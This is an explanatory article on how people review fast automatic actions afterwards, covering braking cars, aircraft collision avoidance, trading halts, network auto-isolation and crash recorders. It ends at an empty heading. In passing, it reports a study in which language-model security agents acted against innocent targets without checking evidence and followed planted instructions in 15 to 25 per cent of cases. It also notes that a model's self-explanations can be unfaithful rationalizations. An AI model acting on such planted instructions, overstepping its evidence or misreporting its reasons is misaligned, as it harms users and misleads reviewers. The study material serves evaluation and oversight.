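# Explaining Fast Autonomous Actions That People Review Only Afterwards

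## Why some automatic actions are reviewed only afterwards

In after-the-fact review, people examine an action that a machine has already taken on its own. This matters most where danger develops faster than a person can respond, for example, when a car brakes for a pedestrian, security software cuts an infected computer off the network, or an exchange suspends trading in a falling share. People judge the action from the data the system stored and from explanations that investigators, software tools or the system itself produce later. Accident investigators, engineers and AI researchers all do some of this work, but they do not always mean the same thing by "explanation".

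A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows the problem at a small scale. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of five vehicles near an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly between the front of that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The account describes no human involvement on Waymo's side until after the collision, when a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions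 to move to the kerb.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Assuming it braked at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, this took about 0.6 seconds and 3 metres. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit at about 14 mph. On the same braking assumption, the car would have hit at 6 mph instead of 14 mph by braking roughly a quarter of a second sooner than the human driver. The impact speed and the human comparison are Waymo's own figures. The NTSB account confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

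### The time budget

The *time budget* is the time between the moment a danger can be detected and the last moment at which acting still helps. For a braking car it follows from school physics. A car moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the pedestrian is a distance d ahead, the car can spend the rest of that distance at full speed while someone or something makes up its mind, so the budget is

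T = d/v − v/2a

A car travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) needs about 14 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian is 30 m ahead, the car has the remaining 16 m, or about 1.1 seconds, to detect the pedestrian, decide what to do and begin braking.

That is roughly how long a person takes to react. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024) divides a driver's response into detecting an object, identifying it as a hazard, deciding what to do, and starting to do it. This takes between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, depending heavily on whether the driver expected anything. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which draws on four braking studies, puts the average response to an unexpected object at about 1.1 seconds and the 95th percentile at 2.0 seconds. So the average driver in the example uses all the available time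 to react and still hits the pedestrian at about 3 m/s. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds, a common estimate for something that moves suddenly into the path, hits the pedestrian at about 10 m/s. If the driver needs 2.0 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes come on.

If the car also needed a second person's permission, the picture would have to reach that person, who would then go through the same four stages, probably with a worse view of the street, and the answer would have to travel back. The car has no time left for these steps.

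The time budget depends on what the action is meant to achieve. If Waymo is right that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked at once, then it was already too late to avoid hitting her when the danger became visible, but there was still time to make the impact milder. The budget also depends on choices that people make earlier. With the same pedestrian at the same distance, halving the car's speed to 7.5 m/s leaves about 3.5 seconds, while raising it to 20 m/s leaves a quarter of a second. An action can therefore be impossible to approve in time partly because of an earlier decision about how fast the car should go on a street like this one, which somebody did have time to think about.

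Airliners carry collision avoidance systems that tell the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) says this instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point of approach. An earlier warning, which only prepares the crew, comes at 20 to 48 seconds. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, the alerts depend on the time left to closest approach, not on distance, and the thresholds are larger at higher altitudes. Half a minute is long by a driver's standards and lets a trained crew fly the manoeuvre the system has picked, but it is hardly enough time to discuss whether the system picked well.

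Intruders in computer networks leave defenders minutes to respond on average, but sometimes only seconds. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measured the time from an intruder's first access to the first move towards other machines in the cases it sees. For criminal groups in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. An analyst who is already watching could approve a response within 29 minutes. Intruders can also steal data without moving to other machines. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that did so less than five minutes after taking over an account. CrowdStrike sells automated defence and has an interest in alarming numbers, but the exact values matter less here than the gap between the average and the fastest case, because a procedure designed for the average is too slow for the fastest intrusions.

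Markets can fall in a similarly short time. In the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the most heavily traded stock-index futures contract lost more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. In a market, the time available to respond depends on how much loss the exchange will tolerate before it intervenes, rather than on a stopping distance.

Volume is a problem as well as speed. CrowdStrike reports that its detection systems produce 14 million leads a day, or about 160 every second, and calls purely manual review of that volume unfeasible. Even if a person had twenty minutes to decide on each lead, there would not be enough people to review them all.

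### Approval, veto and review

People can oversee an automatic action in three ways. With *approval before the act*, the system proposes an action and waits until someone agrees. With *supervision with a veto*, the system acts unless someone stops it. With *review afterwards*, the system acts and people examine the action later.

Approval works only when the time available covers the message, the human decision and the reply. A veto requires less of the supervisor, who has to respond only when something looks wrong, but noticing and judging the problem still take a second or more, so a supervisor with 1.1 seconds to press a button has no practical veto. When an action is easy to undo, the supervisor can veto it afterwards. For example, software can isolate a laptop within a second, and an analyst can review the case ten minutes later and reconnect it, though the laptop's owner loses those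 ten minutes. Hard braking cannot be reversed in this way, because by the time anyone forms a view, the car has stopped or hit something.

When people can review an automatic action only afterwards, they set limits on it in advance. They decide which actions the system may take alone, how strong the evidence of danger must be, and how many needless activations (protective actions taken when there is no real danger) they will accept. Afterwards, they judge what the system did and change the limits if it did badly. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, an overview of research sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, likewise covers human involvement over the whole life of a system, not only at the moment of use.

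Reviewing actions afterwards can be considered a form of control because what reviewers learn from one event can change how the system acts in later ones. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice with which the US road safety regulator opened its own investigation of the Santa Monica crash, estimates that 3,067 vehicles run the same generation of driving system. If reviewers find a fault in that system, they can correct it in all of those vehicles, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. The argument against calling this control is that the correction always comes too late for the event that prompted it. Nothing the investigators conclude can change what happened to the girl who was hit. The correction also depends on the diagnosis, and if reviewers misunderstand why the car acted as it did, they will adjust the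 wrong thing across the whole fleet.

In most discussions of explainable AI, a system recommends something and a person reads the reasons before deciding. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that explanations may directly affect decisions when there is enough time to review and process them. In an emergency there isn't enough time, and extra information can even do harm because it arrives when the operator is busiest. The explanation then has to come at a different time from the action. People can receive part of it earlier, as training in what the system will do and why, and part of it later, as a debriefing.

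The delay makes an explanation harder to check. A passenger who hears "braking for a pedestrian" as the car slows can look up and check, but a reviewer three weeks later has only whatever the system stored. By then everyone also knows how the event turned out, which makes it much easier to produce a sensible reason for the action.

### Four things that people call an explanation

Ask four specialists to explain why a car braked and they may hand over four different kinds of object.

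A *record* is data stored during the event, such as speed, brake pressure, camera images, and perhaps the software's estimate that a shape ahead was a person. Everything else is based on the record, but on its own it shows only the order of events, not their causes. For example, a log may show that the software classified a shape as a pedestrian and that the brakes came on 0.1 seconds later, but the log would look the same if something else had triggered the brakes.

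A *reconstruction* is an account of what happened that investigators build from records and physical evidence. For example, the NTSB based its description of the Santa Monica crash on footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. Reconstructions can differ on basic points. According to NHTSA's opening notice, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the NTSB's account five weeks later, she got out of the fifth vehicle in a queue at a stop sign, and the SUV was standing in front of hers. This difference matters because a careful driver might expect different things from a queue at a junction and from a vehicle double-parked outside a school.

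An *attribution* is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the simplest version for text, a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the estimated importance of the i-th word or word fragment to the model's prediction. One method is to delete or mask each piece in turn and measure how much the output changes. Others use the model's gradients, or fit a simpler model that imitates the original near the case in question. For a car, the pieces would be regions of a camera image. Sun points out that separate scores miss causes that work jointly. For example, a ball and a gap between parked cars might together lead a system to slow down when neither would alone.

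A *self-explanation* is the reason a system gives for its own decision, usually in ordinary language, such as "I braked because a child was entering the road." It is the easiest of the four to read and the only one in the form people use with each other. That form also makes it risky, because a model can generate such a sentence without any connection to the computation that applied the brakes.

Reviewers make mistakes when they treat the record of an action, the system's explanation for it, and a reconstruction of the event as interchangeable. An accurate record of hard braking does not confirm the system's explanation for the braking. A reconstruction can prove that a child was in the road without showing whether the software responded to the child.

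### Faithful, plausible and justified

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what caused the decision, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. Sun treats these as separate dimensions of quality, along with a third, *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve what they wanted it for. Sun also warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process. The term *justified* applies to the action rather than the explanation, and means that the action was right to take, given what the system could detect at the time and the limits that people had set for it.

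An invented case shows how the plausibility of an explanation, its faithfulness and the justification for the action can differ. A car brakes hard outside a row of shops, and its software generates the explanation "Braked because a pedestrian was stepping off the kerb." The video confirms that a pedestrian was doing so. Engineers then rerun the software on the recorded images with the pedestrian edited out, and the car still brakes. When they restore the pedestrian and edit out the dark shadow of an awning across the road, the car drives on. The explanation was therefore plausible but not faithful. The braking was still justified, because there was a person in the way and the cameras could see her. "Braked because of a shadow" would have been a faithful explanation, but most readers would have thought the car had malfunctioned, even though the braking would have been just as justified.

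When a car brakes for a shadow and so stops in time for a pedestrian, reviewers need to know both that braking was right and that the process that led to it was wrong. On a cloudy day, with no shadow, the same car will fail to stop for the same pedestrian. One could reasonably say that braking for a shadow cannot be justified, but that use of the word merges the two findings. A reviewer who accepts the plausible explanation closes the file and leaves the fault in place.

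The sentence about the pedestrian is a *post-hoc rationalization*, a plausible reason composed after a decision that had other causes. The term does not imply an intent to deceive, since people rationalize in good faith. Language models also produce rationalizations.

An action can also be unjustified even when every explanation of its final second is correct. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby, and it expects to examine the car's adherence to posted speed limits. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the site was about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, a distance that takes 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The 2 mph difference matters because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes more road (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping completely from 15 mph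 (15² = 225), so a car doing 15 mph that began to brake at the same point, equally hard, would have stopped just short of the collision. This rough calculation ignores the girl's own movement and does not show that the car broke any rule. It does show that a correct answer to "why did it brake?" can leave open the more important question of whether the car approached with enough caution.

A car can store its speed and position, and an investigator can check them. The cause of a decision inside the software is harder to determine, and the system's own explanation is often the most convenient evidence. Can people trust an explanation given after the fact to state the real cause of the action, and what evidence would show that it does?

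## Deciding in advance what the system may do without approval

People settle part of the explanation for an action before the system acts, when they write a rule, compute a table or train a model and choose how much danger must be present to trigger the action. If the trigger is a short rule and the stored data show that its conditions were met, a later explanation is unlikely to be wrong. If the trigger is a score from a large model, people have decided only how high the score must be, and reviewers still have to find out why the model produced that score.

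### Emergency braking

Almost all new American cars now have automatic emergency braking. Twenty manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), an announcement from IIHS, a US road safety institute. A federal rule from NHTSA will require it on light vehicles, including braking for pedestrians, with tests at speeds of up to 90 mph towards another vehicle and 45 mph towards a pedestrian. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the agency has proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

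The basic trigger is *time to collision*, the gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car doing 8 m/s (18 mph) with a stationary obstacle 6 m ahead has a time to collision of 0.75 seconds. Time to collision alone does not show whether braking must start now, because a faster car with the same 0.75 seconds left would have to brake harder. Some systems therefore also compute the deceleration needed to stop within the gap, here 8²/(2 × 6) = 5.3 m/s², and compare it with the most the brakes can deliver. If that is 7.5 m/s², the car needs 71 per cent of its braking capacity, and after another 0.22 seconds without braking, even full braking will come too late. The car brakes when one of these numbers crosses a threshold that engineers chose before the car was sold.

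The last step is therefore arithmetic on a gap and a speed, which a reviewer can repeat. The earlier steps raise harder questions, because software has to work out from camera images or laser points whether something is there and whether it is in the way. In the invented awning case, the system could have applied the braking rule correctly to an obstacle that did not exist.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

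TCAS, the collision avoidance system on most airliners, applies the same idea to two aircraft by dividing the range between them by their closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, the threshold for instructing the crew is 35 seconds, so two jets meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots trigger it about 9 nautical miles apart. This threshold alone would be reached too late when one aircraft drifts slowly towards another. At a closing speed of 36 knots, they would be only a third of a nautical mile apart. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, 1.1 nautical miles at these altitudes, inside which the range test is met at almost any closing speed. TCAS also applies a similar test to altitude and issues an instruction only when both tests are met.

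TCAS then projects the encounter forward, once for a climb and once for a descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation, favoring one that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude, and then the gentlest instruction that leaves enough separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. A reviewer who has the measurements TCAS used can recompute all of this, including why it chose a climb over a descent. The reviewer cannot tell from the recomputation whether the measurements were right or whether the crew followed the instruction.

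ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces most of these conditions with a table of costs. Its designers describe an encounter as a series of states, each made up of the altitude difference, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the instruction already on display. They assign a very high cost to a near-collision and small costs to issuing an instruction, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter and calculates, for every state s and every possible instruction a, the expected total cost:

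Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and taking the minimum means assuming that the system will choose the lowest-cost instruction from then on. In flight, ACAS X estimates which states the aircraft could be in, averages the stored costs over those states and issues the instruction with the lowest average.

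The penalties determine in advance how cautious the system will be. Suppose a near-collision has a penalty of 1 and an instruction has a penalty of 0.01. An instruction is then worth issuing only if it lowers the risk of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. A reviewer can see this trade-off directly and look up how much better a climb scored than a descent in a given state. But an individual score has no short explanation, because it sums over a great many possible futures.

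Automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses in F-16 and F-35 fighters, takes over from a pilot who has blacked out or lost track of the ground. The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would fly if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin and starts the recovery when the two touch. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s needs roughly 210 m of height for the pull-up and loses another 125 m for every second spent rolling upright first.

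The designers made the system wait until almost the last moment when acting would still help, because fighter pilots fly low and steep on purpose and would switch off anything that kept interrupting them. Waiting also makes the action easier to explain, because the trigger is always the same and the situation has few harmless explanations by the time it fires. An error would have to come from the map, the aircraft's estimate of its own position or the predicted recovery.

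### Trading pauses

US exchanges publish their triggers as percentages. A single share may not trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the best offer falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rises to the top, and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading. Separate circuit breakers stop the whole market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close.

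| What the rule covers | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and some funds, above $3 | 5% band, then 15 seconds at its edge | 5-minute pause, which the exchange can extend |
| Other shares above $3 | 10% band, then 15 seconds at its edge | 5-minute pause, which the exchange can extend |
| Whole market, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% | 15-minute halt, before 3:25 pm only |
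| Whole market, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute halt, before 3:25 pm only |
| Whole market, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Halt for the rest of the day |

Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the 5 per cent band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. For a large company's share with a reference price of $50, the band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. If the best offer stays at $47.50 for 15 seconds, trading stops, and the published rule is enough to explain why the exchange's software stopped it. The rule doesn't explain why the price fell, which is usually what people want to know when they ask why trading stopped.

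### Isolating a device or an account

In network defence, people can specify much less of what triggers an action in advance. Microsoft's Defender software combines alerts from devices, email and user accounts, and cuts a machine off the network or disables an account when it detects with enough confidence that an attacker is using it. Microsoft's documentation lists graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models among the components used for this detection.

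Microsoft, which sells the product, chose to publish a case in which the software isolated a machine at QNET, a direct-selling company, with no analyst involved. At 09:23:20 two detectors raised alerts within the same second, one for a suspicious command and one for a pattern of activity typical of attacks. Over the next 102 seconds, the software correlated the alerts and chose isolation because malicious code was already running on that machine and there was no sign that the attack had spread to others. The machine was off the network 128 seconds after the first alert. That figure excludes the time between the user opening the malicious file, which happened by 09:22 according to Microsoft's timeline, and the first alert.

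Microsoft says it keeps the confidence level for such actions at 99 per cent or higher. This figure is a precision, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 cases the detectors flag are real attacks. It does not measure how many attacks the detectors miss. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) adds that the figure describes detector output, and that the number of mistakes in a particular company also depends on what normally happens on its network. If the average held, a company with 500 automatic isolations a year should expect up to five mistaken ones.

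People decide in advance on the threshold, the permitted actions and the machines to leave alone. Automatic isolation applies only to workstations, and a company can exempt devices such as a tablet in an operating theatre. A reviewer can check all these limits. The alerts show what the software was responding to, but not how much each alert contributed to the score.

People can settle even less in advance for an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, because it also chooses which evidence to look at and whether to look at any. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, put four language models in charge of a simulated network under attack, with tools for reading logs and emails and for containing the attack by isolating machines, blocking web domains and resetting accounts. Each model handled 40 incidents. When they acted, all four identified the real threat, but they also took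 containment actions against innocent targets in 45 to 82.5 per cent of incidents, depending on the model. Only 37.5 to 54.2 per cent of containment actions came after the model had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target. Newer models have replaced these four, so the rates are out of date. Measuring whether an agent looked at the evidence before it acted is still useful, because a reviewer can check this from a log without relying on the reasons the agent gives.

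Developers of such agents often put fixed software between the model and the network. In *CyberLLM* (2026), a design for vehicle security, a fixed playbook chooses the main response, and the language model may only propose additions, giving a reason for each. *PocketAgents* (2026) requires the model to fill in a structured report naming the action, target and scope, and fixed software checks this report before anything changes. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a separate component makes the decision in under 100 milliseconds, while a language model takes a median of 3.78 seconds to write its account of the incident. Because the language model doesn't make the decision, even a fluent account is weak evidence of why the system acted.

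### What a reviewer can read from each kind of trigger

With a fixed rule, a reviewer can state the cause in a sentence, check it with a calculator and work out what would have happened if the gap had been 10 m instead of 6 m. With a computed table, the reviewer can answer the same questions exactly, but has to look up the answers. To find out why the table contains the values it does, engineers can change a penalty used to compute it, recompute the table and see which instructions change. They can also search the table for bad entries before anyone flies with it.

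A learned model offers no comparable list of conditions. The reviewer has the inputs, the score and the threshold, but must experiment to find out what affected the score. This difficulty comes more from the trigger's form than from its behaviour. For example, researchers have trained neural networks to imitate ACAS X-type collision avoidance tables using about a thousandth of the storage. The networks give nearly the same advice as the tables, but a reviewer can't look up the entry behind it.

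A readable trigger can still be a bad one. TCAS without its minimum distance would have been easier to explain but more dangerous. When a readable trigger fails, though, people can usually find out why.

### A simple monitor over a learned system

Engineers can let a capable learned system drive and give a much simpler monitor, which follows a readable rule, the authority to brake. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for a research vehicle in Munich. The monitor has its own laser scanner and receives only the planned path from the main driving software. From that path it computes the strip of road that the car's body will pass over. It checks the objects inside the strip ten times a second and ignores everything outside it.

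The monitor can brake in three ways. Before it has a reliable measure of an object's motion, it brakes if the object has been inside the stopping zone for two scans, or at once if the object is already close and blocks enough of the path. When it can predict the motion, it brakes if the remaining time or the required deceleration has been critical for three scans. In less clear cases it gives position and timing a score between 0 and 1 each, and combines them:

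R = 1 − (1 − position score)(1 − timing score)

The car brakes if R stays at 0.89 or above for two scans. When the car is travelling at 8 m/s with an obstacle 6 m ahead, Pan and colleagues' settings give a timing score of 0.81. On this route, that scan counts towards braking only if the position score is at least 0.42. One scan later, the gap is 5.2 m and the timing score is 0.97, which is enough for that scan to count whatever the position score.

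A log of the monitor can therefore record which condition fired and with what values. This record explains the override faithfully because the recorded condition is the one that triggered the brake command. In simulated crossings, the monitor issued 39,475 commands. The position rule fired first in 10,148 of them, the timing rule in 7,017 and the combined score in 22,310. The combined score therefore accounts for more than half the cases, and its explanation is two numbers and a formula, which is less convenient than a sentence but just as easy to check.

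The explanation "the monitor braked because an object was in the stopping zone" covers only the override. It does not show why the main software planned a path through the object, or whether the software had detected it at all, so a reviewer who stops there leaves the original mistake unexplained.

### Missed dangers and needless activations

Pan and colleagues also measured what their thresholds cost. They simulated 200,000 encounters in which a pedestrian-sized object crossed in front of a car travelling at 3 to 30 km/h. In 93,840 of these, even braking at the first sight of the object would not have prevented a collision. The other 106,160 divide as follows:

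| | Monitor braked | Monitor did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collision ahead | 26,276 | 8,387 |
| No collision ahead | 799 | 70,698 |

The monitor missed 24.2 per cent of the avoidable collisions and braked needlessly in 1.12 per cent of the harmless encounters. The number of misses is high partly because the monitor waits for a second or third scan before braking, so that a single noisy measurement doesn't trigger an emergency stop. Each extra scan takes 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 0.8 m. Pan and colleagues accept this delay because they expect the main software to deal with any pedestrian who stays visible for longer.

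The 26,276 successes count the times the system issued a brake command, not the collisions it avoided. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before the impact that would have followed without braking. The simulated brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and about 0.15 seconds more to build up force, so the average command leaves very little time to slow down.

Even with a needless activation rate of 1.12 per cent, most of the monitor's emergency stops could be needless, because real streets contain far more harmless crossings than dangerous ones. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 would end in an avoidable collision and the simulated rates hold. In 100,000 crossings, the monitor would brake for 76 of the 100 real dangers and for about 1,120 of the harmless encounters, so roughly 94 per cent of its emergency stops would be needless. The real share should be lower, since many everyday crossings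 are easier to judge than the simulated ones, where the object reached the middle of the car's path within three seconds of the car. But the calculation shows why engineers accept some missed dangers to keep false alarms down. One needless stop does not prove a fault if the makers knowingly accepted a certain rate of them, so reviewers need to know that rate.

Results were much better when the danger was a braking car ahead. The monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. Pan and colleagues found that in these cases the car approached a stationary vehicle so slowly that neither the remaining time nor the required deceleration reached its threshold before contact. The same simulation produced four needless stops, but it contained only 18 harmless encounters, which is too few to estimate a rate.

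### Actions that people can undo

People can tolerate more needless activations when each is easier to undo. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion for automating a security action. In this scheme, an accountable person defines in advance an "action envelope", the class of actions that software may take at speed because the organisation can reverse them soon enough. Software may isolate a production machine without approval only if someone has tested the machine's automatic restoration. It may not take an action outside the envelope without a person's approval, even when the action cannot wait.

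The last rule would not work for a car, because a failure to brake is as irreversible as an emergency stop. Withholding the action is therefore no safer in principle. A car can release its brakes after half a second if the obstacle turns out to be a plastic bag, although it may already have been hit from behind. A swerve is harder to reverse, because the car has already left its lane and may have hit something. Where designers cannot rely on reversal, they can limit what the system may do or when it may act. The Munich monitor can brake but cannot steer, and the fighter's system acts only when doing nothing would probably be fatal.

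Even a reversible action has lasting effects. An exchange can lift a pause after five minutes, but anyone who needed to sell during the pause has missed that sale. According to Microsoft's documentation, security staff can undo every automatic action, yet trackr.live points out that the user of a wrongly isolated laptop may be unable to reach anyone for 90 minutes. On some remote-access set-ups, isolation also cuts the machine's connection to the Defender service. People therefore need to test reversal before they rely on it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable humans must decide beforehand which actions count as reversible, rather than letting the agent decide while it is running. Its example is a defence agent that may contain a threat temporarily but needs an operator's confirmation for any lasting policy change.

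### Whether network defence needs unapproved action at all

Security companies often say that attackers now move at "machine speed" and that defenders have to let software respond alone. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues more generally that defences that move at the speed of human decisions no longer work. Many organisations have held back because they fear disruption. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, the head of one security start-up describes the worry of being fired for taking down the chief executive's email.

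Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the argument is marketing. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026) points out that fast automated attacks are decades old. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day, and in 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow by comparison. The defences that stop even the fastest attacks are not new and do not need AI, and he would rather prepare them in advance than react with AI during an attack.

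flyingpenguin's reply to Hutchins, *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, disputes his evidence but not his conclusion. It objects that he accepts CrowdStrike's figures for how fast intruders move but rejects its figure for how many use AI, though both come from the same data. It also cites an amateur who broke into at least fourteen companies with commercial AI tools. But it agrees that the basics work, and it counts automatic quarantine, dividing a network into sealed segments, and changing passwords regularly among them.

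Automatic quarantine is an action taken without approval, and Hutchins's examples support allowing it. If infections double every 8.5 seconds, they grow more than a hundredfold in a minute, too fast for an analyst to approve each response. His history counts against the claim that defenders need AI, but it supports the claim that some responses cannot wait for a person. Ghanem's answer to the speed problem fits this evidence better than either side's slogan, because people still decide, but they do so in advance for a whole class of actions.

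The argument for leaving the response to people is that a wrong response can do damage. Schneier on Security's *Security Orchestration and Incident Response* (2017) argued that automation works where certainty is high, as in antivirus software and firewalls, but fails in incident response because it is too uncertain. ISACA, a professional association, warns that unmonitored automatic defence can lock out legitimate users and do more harm than the original problem. An attacker can also try to cause such harm. In Barnes's tests, planted instructions that fitted the context of an incident led the models to take a compromised action in 15 to 25 per cent of cases.

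Prevention reduces how often defenders have to take this risk. Dividing a network into segments, for example, gives analysts more time to think when it keeps an intruder from reaching the next machine. It does not help against an intruder who takes data straight from the first account, as the group in CrowdStrike's report did in under five minutes. In such cases, a short, reversible block that people have authorised in advance is easier to justify than waiting for approval or letting an agent do whatever it chooses.

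## Recording the seconds around the action

Reviewers can check whether a system kept to its limits only if there is a record of what it measured and did. Most of this data stays in a computer's working memory for a fraction of a second before newer data replaces it. Engineers therefore have to choose beforehand which data to keep, how often to sample it, and what should trigger saving it.

### How a crash recorder works

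An *event data recorder* saves vehicle data from the seconds around a crash, and is usually in the same module as the electronics that fire the airbags. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), which amends the US rule known as Part 563, describes how it works. The recorder continuously writes new data over the oldest in a reserved block of working memory the size of one record. When a crash passes a set threshold, the recorder copies the block into permanent memory. A capacitor powers the copying in case the crash has cut off the battery. Investigators then read the record with a download tool, which manufacturers must make commercially available.

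Under the US rule, the trigger is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. If an airbag fires in a crash, the recorder locks the record of that crash so that later events cannot overwrite it.

Every recorder covered by the rule must store three series of readings from before the crash: speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on. If a manufacturer also records engine speed, steering, anti-lock braking or stability control, the same timing requirements apply. The rule does not require anyone to fit a recorder, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one that complies.

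### From five seconds to twenty

Until the 2024 amendment, the rule required 5 seconds of data at 2 readings a second, or 11 readings of each quantity. The amendment raised this to 20 seconds at 10 readings a second, or 201 readings. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car travels 15 m between readings at the old rate and 3 m at the new one.

Suppose driving software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, brakes lightly for 0.3 seconds and then releases the brakes. If the recorder takes a reading every half second, there is a 40 per cent chance that it misses the braking. The record would then show a small drop in speed and no braking. At ten readings a second, about three would show the brake on.

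Even at the higher rate, a reading labelled "one second before" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. In the earlier example of a car approaching a pedestrian, the total time available was 1.1 seconds. A recorder could therefore meet the rule without showing whether the brakes came on at the start of that time or near the end.

NHTSA based the longer window on research by Virginia Tech. In recorder data from real crashes, five-second recordings missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of road departures. Twenty seconds would cover the driver's pre-crash actions in 90 per cent of crashes. SAE, an engineering association, objected that the researchers had measured how long drivers act, not how much data investigators need to find a cause. It also said the extra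 seconds would mostly show a car driving steadily. General Motors said eight seconds was more than enough. NHTSA replied that driver error often causes crashes, so investigators need to see what the driver did.

That reply is weaker when software is driving, because pedal and steering data don't show why the software acted. Several commenters, including the NTSB, wanted the rule to cover more kinds of data, such as the state of driver-assistance systems. NHTSA left this for a possible later rule because Congress had asked it only how long recorders should record.

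The longer record will also be phased in slowly. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, moved the start from September 2027 to September 2028. Large manufacturers must then meet the new standard in 25 per cent of their recorder-equipped vehicles, rising by 25 points a year to all of them from September 2031. NHTSA estimates the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. It accepted the industry's argument that redesigning models mid-production would be disruptive, and that some manufacturers might switch their recorders off instead, which a voluntary standard allows. In 2024 it had said it did not share this concern. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay because it thought the change needed only minor software work and a little memory.

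### What the crash recorder leaves out

The reason an automated car braked is in the outputs of its perception and planning software. The perception software lists the objects it has detected, with their type, position and motion, and the planning software chooses a path. The US rule does not require a recorder to store either output. In the invented case of the car that braked for an awning's shadow, a standard recorder would store the same speeds and braking whether the car had responded to the shadow or to the pedestrian.

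It would probably store nothing, because hitting a pedestrian hardly slows a car. By conservation of momentum, a 2,000 kg car that hits a 30 kg child at 50 km/h loses about 0.7 km/h. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes off another 4.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total of 5 km/h is well below the 8 km/h trigger, and with an 80 kg adult it would be only about 6 km/h. Alhabib and Yadav (2024) confirm in *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* that many crashes with pedestrians and cyclists leave no record for this reason.

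By the same arithmetic, most emergency stops that end without a collision go unrecorded. Reviewers therefore cannot compare the crashes with needless activations or with the times the system worked.

Changing the trigger would help with both problems. Carmakers' and suppliers' associations have proposed that the UN's crash recorder rule, Regulation 160, add triggers for impacts with vulnerable road users and for automatic emergency braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. For braking events, the recorder would also store the time to collision in steps of 0.1 seconds. Reviewers could then compare the software's estimate with its braking threshold. In June 2026, governments and industry still disagreed about how often recorders should sample data.

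### The Molly problem

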